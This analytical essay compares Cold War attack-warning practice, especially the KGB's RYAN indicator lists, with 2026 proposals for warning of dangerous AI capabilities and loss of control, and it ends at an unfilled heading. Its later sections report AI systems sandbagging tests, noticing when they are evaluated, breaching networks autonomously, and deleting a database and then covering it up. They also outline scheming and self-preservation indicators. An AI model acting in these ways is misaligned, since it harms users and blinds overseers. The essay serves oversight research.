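# Early Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities When Signs Are Rare, Ambiguous and Open to Manipulation

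## What a warning system watches for, and why the signs are poor

An early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities collects signs that an AI model, or someone who uses or builds one, can do serious harm, and alerts people who can act in time. Intelligence services built such systems to warn of military attack after the Second World War, and public health agencies use them to detect epidemics. Systems for AI are newer and less settled. They rely mostly on the results of tests on new models, along with records of misuse, accident reports, disclosures by employees and whatever outsiders can observe.

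A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, long-term planning and spreading copies of itself. The paper covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst cases to combine several capabilities, some of which a user or a hired helper could supply, so checking each capability separately may underestimate the overall danger.

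Warning analysts distinguish *indicators* from *indications*. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take to prepare for hostilities, and that analysts therefore watch for. An indication is an observation that such a step is under way. It can be a confirmed fact, a photograph, a fragment of a report or even the absence of something. In AI, an indicator could be "a model breaks into a well-defended network without human help", and a test in which a particular model does so would be an indication.

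A warning can be right or wrong, and so can silence, which gives four outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

Even afterwards, it is sometimes unclear which cell a case belongs in. In October 1962 the Soviet Union thought an American attack on its missile bases in Cuba was likely and withdrew the missiles, so the United States never attacked. On Grabo's reasoning, a Soviet analyst who had warned of an attack would still have been right.

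### A judgement that has to reach someone

Cynthia Grabo was an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning from 1949. She wrote her book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. Its examples come from the Cold War, but its general principles apply to AI better than readers might expect.

Grabo argues that a warning is always a judgement of probability from incomplete evidence, even though officials who face a threat want a yes or a no. Nobody can prove in advance that an event will happen if it depends on other people's decisions. Collecting more facts does not automatically produce a warning. A few indications have sometimes convinced the right people, while well-documented lists have led to nothing. She also observed that in past crises the judgement closest to correct had often come from a minority within each agency, and that bringing in more people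 tended to dilute it.

Her other rule is that a warning does not exist until a decision-maker has received it and recognised it as a warning. Grabo describes agencies that, after a crisis, search their old publications for ominous phrases to show how well they had done. Those phrases were deep inside long factual reports, and a busy official may have had time to read only the first paragraph.

Grabo's main example is China's intervention in Korea in 1950. American and allied forces under the United Nations were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if those forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. When President Truman and General MacArthur met on 15 October, both had assessments that intervention was unlikely.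 Around 26 October American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea, and later they took prisoners and identified units. Analysts were slow to accept the buildup across the border in Manchuria, and most estimates put it at half its real size or less, but they did accept that it was substantial. On 15 November the committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo calls a substantial warning, though not as clear or loud as it might have been.

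Nobody halted the advance or prepared defences against even the possibility of a major attack. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November and brought the allied forces close to disaster. In the table's terms this was a correct warning, but it protected no one. Grabo is defending the record of the profession she spent her career in, and she concedes that no one can say who read the November judgement or who believed it. That doubt does not undermine her conclusion that, without action, the quality of the analysis made no difference. She thinks one staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing MacArthur in time.

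### What an adversary can do and what it intends

Korea also bears on an old military precept that intelligence should estimate what the enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo thinks this is sound advice for a commander in the field. The allied advance went wrong because its planners presumed that China did not intend to intervene and so disregarded its ability to do so. Governments, however, expect to hear what an adversary is going to do, and Grabo denies that intentions are always harder to judge than capabilities. Analysts have repeatedly underestimated the size of armies during a buildup. Grabo connects capabilities to intentions by arguing that an extraordinary buildup of force is often the best single evidence of intent, since states do not usually pay for one without expecting to use the force.

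Shevlane and colleagues draw a similar line for AI, between what a model is capable of and its propensity to use those capabilities for harm. Their rule of thumb resembles the commander's. They treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. Grabo's inference from buildup to intent applies much less well to AI. A state masses an army on a border for a reason, but a developer can train a model for general usefulness and get skill at deception or hacking without having sought it, so the skill is weak evidence of anyone's plans. The intent to cause harm can also come later, from someone who gains access to the model.

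### Where signs about AI come from

Developers test their own models during training and before release. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this testing, because a developer's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Government institutes also test models, in the American and British cases partly under voluntary agreements with companies. Even specialists may revise their first judgment of a sign. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the center combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time.

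The most striking recent sign came from the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the designers had not planted a way in. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions may have made the attack easier than one on a real company, but larger budgets or a human guiding the model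 could improve the results. The test does not measure the size of either effect, so it is unclear how well the models would do against a real company.

Records of misuse come from actual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. By the summer of 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) was describing steep growth in misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. These records are far from complete, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

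Incident reports may come from a victim who does not know what caused the incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. About a week later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken in during an internal test.

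Insiders matter because much happens before release. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. The paper proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, along with legal protection for employees who speak up.

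Outside observation of computing infrastructure is the least developed source of warning signs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes adapting open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to search for AI systems that have escaped human control. Investigators would compare internet address records, public logs of security certificates and data about hosting services, looking for unexpected connections or for copies of a system where none should be. The paper also recommends that practitioners start recording what normal activity by AI agents looks like. Without that baseline, they will struggle to tell what is unexpected.

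These sources differ in how much *lead time* they give, which is the time between a warning and the moment when protection must be in place. A test before release can give months, while an incident report may give none.

### Who may shape the signs

Signs of dangerous AI capabilities can pass through at least three parties with reasons or tendencies to distort them, whereas a storm does not react to the people forecasting it.

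Malicious users want help from a model without attracting attention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Each step may look harmless to a monitor.

A developer or a state with something to conceal can also manipulate the signs. A developer that trains a model directly on the safety tests will get reassuring but meaningless results. Shevlane and colleagues compared doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during tests. A model can also be trained on the tests by accident, when test questions posted online end up in the training data. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for evaluators to keep their tests secure. Companies also have legitimate commercial reasons for secrecy, so a company hiding a bad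 result can look from outside like one protecting a trade secret. *Signals in the Noise* advises analysts to treat companies' safety disclosures as critically as any other source.

The last party that could distort the signs is the model itself, which may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell them apart. Grabo's analysts had to cope with governments that hid tanks, but a tank could not detect that it was being measured and change its performance.

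### How model testing became "early warning"

The name "early warning system" goes back to May 2023, when *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), published on the website of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, presented a paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The paper proposed that a developer study weaker models before beginning a large training run and try to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The developer repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, it can pause, change its methods or train a smaller model. Outside researchers and auditors examine the finished model before release, and testing continues afterwards because users discover abilities that nobody anticipated. The paper also described weaknesses in this approach. GPT-3, an early language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting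 it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small models don't reveal them. Good test results could also lead to too much trust.

Company policies soon adopted these terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The threshold must be below the critical level by at least as much as the model might improve between tests. The review gave the company half marks for tracking risk, on the grounds that it should also track indicators other than capabilities.

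By 2025, several developers had announced that new models had triggered early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and had added safeguards as a precaution. Yet Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, found that reliable testing was harder than a year earlier. Test results before release do not reliably predict how models behave in real use, and models now more often distinguished tests from deployment and exploited loopholes in the tests.

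The system can still work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September and reported delays to parts of the model's development and release. Unlike in Korea, an uncertain warning led to action within days. The warning did not have to pass between organisations, because the same company ran the tests, judged the results and controlled the model.

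### Rare, ambiguous and open to manipulation

All these sources share three difficulties. The first is that the events that matter most are *rare*, so there are few past cases from which to learn what usually precedes them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented", and a watcher in June 2026 would have had no earlier incidents like it to consult.

Most signs are also *ambiguous*. A few days before that intrusion, an internal software repository at OpenAI went down under heavy load, which can happen for many ordinary reasons. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents had overloaded the repository, and that an investigation then showed they had compromised it. How much such a sign should raise concern depends on how often outages have innocent causes and how common the danger was to begin with.

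Finally, the signs are *manipulable*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 answered questions from a dangerous-capability test after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove the capability. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether to do badly on purpose and whether the exercise was a test of its honesty. A low score alone therefore cannot show whether a model is weak or is strong and underperforming.

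## How indicator checklists are made, and what went wrong with the KGB's

Warning analysts cope with rare and ambiguous signs by deciding what to look for before a crisis begins. Their usual tool is an indicator list, a checklist of the steps an adversary would take leading up to the feared event. According to Grabo, American intelligence agencies began writing such lists in about 1948 to detect Soviet preparations for war. Some thirty years later, the Soviet Union set up its own search for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Translated KGB and East German documents describe that search in unusual detail. It produced many signs of an attack that never came.

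### Working backwards from an attack

The analyst starts with the feared event and asks what has to happen first. According to Grabo, a state planning a conventional invasion must at minimum supply its forces for combat, move them or at least put them on alert, and issue the order to attack. Many other steps are optional, such as preparing its population for war or shifting its economy. The absence of a required step is informative because an army without ammunition, for example, cannot attack that day, but a government that has not prepared public opinion may have skipped that step.

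Analysts fill in the list from general history, the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace studying that behaviour. She preferred crises that had ended in war, because when a crisis ends peacefully, nobody can be sure which of the observed activities were preparations for an attack. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 taught Western analysts so much about Soviet mobilisation that they revised their lists. But analysts who study mainly crises that ended in war learn which signs came before wars, not how often those signs appeared when no war followed.

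Each item then needs breaking down into things a person could observe. "Mobilisation of manpower" is too vague to watch for, so a good list may have a dozen or more entries under it. Someone also has to be responsible for each entry. Grabo describes new kinds of information going unused for weeks or months, partly because no one in the organisation was assigned to handle them.

Finally, the watchers have to record what is normal. They can't tell whether a car park outside a ministry is unusually full unless they know how full it usually is. *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), by East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), calls it a "proven axiom" that analysts can evaluate unusual events only against a continuously observed normal situation. The Stasi set up a permanent situation room partly for this reason.

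Knowing what is normal is hard. Grabo writes that agencies regularly judge a foreign country's situation to be normal on very little evidence, and that they are usually right only because things are normal about 95 percent of the time. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and the equipment for whole missile regiments to Cuba, and no rumour of the preparations inside the Soviet Union reached the West. American analysts noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by ship.

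### What a list can and cannot do

Grabo had modest expectations of the lists she helped to write, and says that the "mere ticking off of items" has never produced a warning. Even a major crisis with a national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and intelligence collectors will see only part of that fraction. Every crisis also brings events that nobody had thought to include. The number of ticked items is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because it can be low before a war, or high only because collectors had a good view.

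Analysts had also tried sorting items by how long before an attack they should occur, but gave this up as misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made its preparations in a few days.

Grabo thought much of an indicator list's value came from writing it, because specialists in subjects such as supply had to work with people who understood warning to think through what the adversary would do. The finished list often went into a safe. A long general document is little help to an officer abroad who notices something ominous and needs to know exactly what to look for in their city, so Grabo thought short lists for particular places might be more useful.

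She had more faith in a chronology, a dated record of every development that might bear on the problem. It should include rumours, marked as such, and actions by the analyst's own side that could have provoked a reaction. Each entry goes under the date of the event, not the date the report arrived, so preparations that began in the same week appear together even if news of them arrived a month apart.

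Critics objected that a chronology makes unrelated events look connected. Grabo accepted this as a fair criticism of careless analysts, but replied that after a crisis people nearly always judge more of the information to have been relevant than they did at the time. Her examples, though, are mostly cases in which something did happen. She also wanted analysts to hold on to a suspicious item until they had a satisfactory innocent explanation, and to treat what they could prove as the minimum of what was going on. These are good rules for watching a state that really is mobilising, but if it isn't, they can make harmless events look like a threat. Grabo relied on the analyst's judgement to prevent this. She said experienced warning analysts had often calmed alarms that began with a few rumours, but the Soviet search had few people in a position to do that.

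### A search that began with its answer

The KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, spoke to a closed meeting of KGB officers. As Fischer recounts in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study published by the CIA, Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to watch for the signs, but the officers had been given the conclusion before they had a list of what to look for.

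Soviet leaders did have grounds for worry. They remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941. The United States was rapidly building up its forces, and its ships and aircraft ran secret probing operations close to Soviet territory. It also planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that these could hit targets in the Soviet Union within four to six minutes.

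Part of the alarm came from a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes it most fully. About 200 employees maintained its database of 40,000 weighted elements, and the state planning agency supplied figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The model scored the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political power on a scale that set the United States at 100. KGB specialists believed the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have liked 70, and they regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

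This score measured relative strength, not American preparations for an attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Under that assumption, any Soviet economic decline would register as a growing danger of war, whatever the Americans intended. More data could make the comparison more precise, but it could not test the assumption. The choice of data had a similar weakness, since the elements reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

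It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The Politburo, the country's top political committee, is said to have received monthly reports based on it. The board suspected that numbers appealed to the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that they had made contingency plans based on the scores.

### Reports that their authors doubted

The KGB's stations abroad received their first instructions in November 1981. The unit that wrote them had asked for more time, and some officers in the field thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requirements. A longer directive followed in February 1983. It set seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a commentary on the East German documents by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer. Officers were to identify evacuation sites and shelters, estimate blood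 bank stocks, and watch military bases, government decision-makers, and the heads of churches and banks.

The KGB based the tasks on the belief that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations and preparations that outsiders could detect. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between the preliminary decision and the strike. It also told stations to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. This rule is sensible in principle because it distinguishes stations that found nothing from those that did not look.

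The London station learned that headquarters wanted signs of an attack. The board reports that none of the political officers working on RYAN there believed an attack was near, and that two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They still sent in what they could find. One officer forwarded a story about a local blood donor campaign because it matched a requirement, and in March 1984 headquarters singled it out as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC.

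These reports usually went to Moscow without context or a precise source, so a newspaper story could look like secret intelligence. Headquarters took them as support for its fears and asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle. For years, historians had little Soviet evidence about RYAN apart from his account. Documents presented by History News Network have since supported his description of the KGB's efforts.

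Secrecy made it harder for officers to correct headquarters' assessment. Markus Wolf, who headed East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that the KGB gave its operational units abroad assignments derived from the indicator list but not the list itself. He wrote that this was partly to protect the list and partly to avoid formulaic reports. An officer who reported on blood donors therefore could not see how headquarters would use the report, or what else it was counting.

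Moscow also could not safely treat agreement between allied services as confirmation, because Wolf's service committed to revising its own catalogue in strict agreement with the KGB's. Two services that look for the same signs and interpret them the same way are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The staff tested a new procedure and simulated a gradual move from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had stayed at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

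Relations between the superpowers were the worst they had been in about twenty years. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and that month a Soviet satellite system had also wrongly reported American missile launches. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill. An exercise of this kind was also hard to judge with any indicator list, because it deliberately imitated the last steps before a nuclear war. Warsaw Pact planners had long assumed that a real NATO attack would begin under cover of a large exercise.

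On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on an increased state of alert at American bases. Jones, in his part of the commentary by Schaefer and colleagues, quotes Gordievsky as calling this alert non-existent. If he was right, Moscow was asking its officers to confirm something that had not happened.

The Soviet military also reacted. The board found that the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Air units suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. By 11 November the alert was evidently over. The American officers in charge of the exercise had seen evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were at an unusual level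 of alert, but did nothing in response. The board thought this was the right decision, made by instinct and without guidance.

Grabo recommended keeping a chronology that lists one's own actions next to the adversary's, but neither side had one. The American analysts who assessed the war scare in 1984 acknowledged that nobody had compared the two sides' simultaneous movements in detail. Without that comparison, they could not tell how much of the Soviet behaviour was a reaction to American military activity.

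### How near war came

Some historians rank that week second only to the Cuban missile crisis among the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, while others think the danger has been exaggerated.

The advisory board is the most important source supporting the first view. It concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, and that the situation could have become extremely dangerous if bad luck or faulty intelligence had made NATO's moves look like a real attack. Soviet military thinkers believed that whoever launched a mass nuclear strike first would have a large advantage, so a false warning could have created pressure to act. The board also noted that commanders had ordered many of their precautions in secret, which is strong evidence against the theory that the war scare was merely propaganda, because propaganda only works if people see it. The documents presented by History News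 Network show that concern about the risk of war in the autumn of 1983 reached the Politburo and the General Staff.

American intelligence agencies had taken the opposite view in May 1984. They judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, partly because Soviet forces as a whole had not moved to combat readiness. The board accepted that nobody had detected preparations on that scale, but doubted that the United States would have seen as many signs as it expected.

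Some of the Soviet leaders' private remarks also suggest less alarm. In 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Fischer concluded in 1997 that the fear was genuine, though exaggerated. He still thought so in his later commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, but he admitted that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised him, and he now thought the Soviet leaders had been nervous rather than terrified.

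The board's reasoning also deserves caution. The board acknowledged that some of the strange Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations when taken one piece at a time, but it read the pieces together as a pattern. A KGB analyst could have defended the RYAN files the same way. The evidence supports the view that some leaders really were afraid and some units took real precautions, but it does not show that anyone was close to ordering a strike. Jones notes that no RYAN report from November 1983 was available to historians, so they cannot check what the KGB told its leaders that month.

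### The list that nobody shortened

The East German documents show that RYAN grew in 1984, although Gordievsky believed that it began to wind down that year. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division to run it and set aside 300 posts for the work across the whole organisation.

In August, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, travelled to Berlin to explain the system. Some of his advice was very good. Wolf recorded him saying that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so the United States could decide to attack without taking most of the steps on the list. He said the list should therefore include only signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack. He also warned his hosts against being misled by the sheer number of Western measures. He wanted the allied services to map which areas each could watch, where they needed to overlap and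 where they had gaps.

The first of these points undermined the whole approach, because the 1983 instructions relied on a week or more of visible preparation, and forces already on alert may need very little. Fischer thinks the KGB's researchers worked backwards from 1941, when an attacker had to mobilise armies and prepare a population, rather than from the kind of attack they were trying to detect. He also thinks some of the indicators mirrored how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war.

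Shapkin's advice did not shorten the list his own service, the KGB, was handing out. Three days after the date of Wolf's note, Wolf's service circulated the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The entries include many official cars in the White House car park, officials leaving dinners unexpectedly, former presidents arriving in Washington, the closing of large museums and the mass slaughter of livestock.

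Other entries are much more serious, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from storage and the hurried departure of missile submarines from their bases. Jones thinks the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than the shorter version Gordievsky published does. But the catalogue doesn't specify how much more a submarine's departure should count than a museum's closing. Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked its indicators, given them numerical weights, or decided how many would amount to a warning. The KGB had assigned weights to the 40,000 elements of its model of world power, but apparently not to the indicators its officers were supposed to watch.

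Many of the entries also depend on one another. The KGB catalogue separately lists an emergency meeting of the National Security Council, a full car park, cancelled speeches and officials working late, but any sudden crisis in Washington could cause all four. Cancelled leave, extra guards and the issue of protective equipment each appear twice, once for American bases abroad and once for the bases of NATO armies. A single alert across the alliance would therefore produce six ticks, which an analyst could mistake for six independent pieces of evidence.

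The checklist also treats exercises inconsistently. One entry covers unusual activity at NATO headquarters unless it is part of a large exercise, which is a reasonable way to remove false alarms. But elsewhere the checklist counts extensive exercises as a sign of attack, and another entry covers troops who stay at increased readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise.

By the spring of 1986, the Stasi reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators in the catalogue, or 77 percent, though to varying degrees. Historians differ over whether this was the KGB's catalogue or the East German one based on it. Either way, little can be learned from the percentage about the chance of detecting an attack. In the same report, the Stasi called for more work on the political and military leadership and admitted that there was no reliable way to monitor America's strategic nuclear forces. The indispensable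 steps towards an attack would occur in those places, so a service could raise its coverage by watching blood banks and slaughterhouses across Europe and still miss the decision to launch.

The Stasi had noticed part of the problem. It made the search for "key indicators", those considered especially plausible, an important project for 1986, five years after RYAN began. Until then, according to the report, the work had involved collecting as many indicators as possible. Yet the report also proposes expanding the catalogue every year, and its appendix adds more than forty entries.

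### Signs in every direction

Several of the additions made almost any change suspicious. It was a sign of tension if transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin increased or was restricted, if Western soldiers visited East Berlin much more often or stopped coming, or if West German border forces grew or withdrew. Western intelligence services could arouse suspicion by reinforcing their officers abroad, by reducing their activities, or by keeping to their usual routine when the Stasi expected them to become busier.

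It can be reasonable to treat both a rise and a fall in the same activity as warning signs. Before a war, a government might rush soldiers into a city or pull them out, and either could be a departure from normal. But the usual level of activity must then count as reassurance. Suppose traffic stays within its normal range in 90 out of 100 months in peacetime, but in only 60 out of 100 before an attack. An abnormal month is then four times as likely before an attack as in peacetime, a comparison statisticians call a likelihood ratio. A normal month is less likely before an attack, so it should make the analyst a little less worried. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent, so they cannot all be higher when an attack is coming.

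The entry about an unchanged routine is defensible only if other changes have already been established as signs of an attack. In that case, an intelligence service that carried on as usual while every other Western agency rushed about might be hiding something. In its additions, the Stasi found calm behaviour suspicious because it expected war, then treated that behaviour as support for the expectation. The appendix identifies no observation that should reduce the alarm.

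The board criticised the American estimates of 1984 for explaining away facts that did not fit the propaganda theory. It wanted major estimates to set out each plausible explanation in full, with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. This would have helped the KGB as well, because an analyst comparing several explanations has to ask how well each accounts for a new fact. A blood drive fits preparation for war, but it fits an ordinary appeal for donors at least as well, so it should barely change an analyst's estimate of the risk of war.

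The KGB kept looking for signs of attack even as relations with the United States improved. Its monthly report for October 1986, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators*, recorded that NATO governments were consulting each other more after the American and Soviet leaders had met in Reykjavik. The report for May 1988 noted that American agencies were busy preparing for another summit and that the National Security Council had held extraordinary meetings about Panama. Such meetings were the first political measure listed in the 1984 catalogue. The KGB was still compiling its monthly report on indicators of a surprise nuclear attack in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, later dismissed RYAN as window dressing that amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in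 the next few days.

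## Checklists proposed for dangerous AI

In 2026, three groups of researchers published lists of warning signs for *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. One group adapted military indicator lists, another used the methods of open-source intelligence, and the third started from psychological and criminological theories of harmful behaviour. Because the lists focus on loss of control, they are little help against criminals who misuse a model that follows their instructions.

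The failure of the KGB's list suggests questions to ask about any new list. Can harm happen without a given item? How often does that item also appear in harmless systems? Could anything on the list make an analyst less worried?

### Seven indicators

The list closest to Cold War practice comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed seven indicators in *AI Loss of Control Risk* after two crisis simulations, interviews, and four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

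| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow its operators' |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors |
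| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its authorised limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that gave good results in training but fails in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour over time in use |

Like Grabo, they separate indicators from indications. They collected published examples of indications and concluded that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use.

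None of the seven is necessary for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention a "passive" form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. That could happen even with an honest system that follows its instructions.

Harmless systems can also show several of the indicators, because no item on the list measures how capable a system is. One of the report's examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal, is clear but harmless. A program learned to play a simple video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept running to the right.

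The indicators also overlap. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. An analyst could therefore record three indicators for one cover-up, much as the KGB's list would have counted a single NATO alert six times. The Institute's warning levels depend partly on how many indicators occur together, so this overcounting could raise the level.

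### Six warning levels

The scale runs from 0 to 5. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployment |
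| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
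| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects on other systems or critical infrastructure |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), an interview with the authors, Ritika Verma explained that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can still, in theory, be reversed. People can still intervene and correct course at Level 3, but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4.

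This rule is simple but does not always agree with the conditions in the table. The deleted database incident met three of the conditions for Level 4, since it showed three indicators, involved concealment and caused harm. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2.

The phrase "and/or" makes the criteria for Level 4 ambiguous. If Level 4 requires everything listed before that phrase, one terrible incident could not qualify, because a single incident is not widespread. If any one condition is enough, an incident with slight but measurable harm would rank above a repeated pattern of serious near misses. The executive summary also omits the two-indicator condition for Level 3, so a policymaker who read only the summary might grade an incident lower than a colleague who read the full table.

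It is also unclear whether a level describes the whole industry, as "widespread production incidents" does, or a single event, as "three or more indicators in a single case" does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by how severe and persistent they are, rather than by how many indicators they show, on a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

The Institute's scale has no rule for moving down a level. Level 1 requires that indications have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations, and the table gives no period after which an old production incident stops counting. Taken literally, these criteria mean the world can never return to Level 1 after one such incident. A time limit, such as counting only the past twelve months, would fix this.

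Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level. They warn that loss of control may happen in unforeseen ways, that the systems involved may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond. If they are right about the last two points, a Level 4 warning would leave very little time to act.

### Grading OpenAI's incidents

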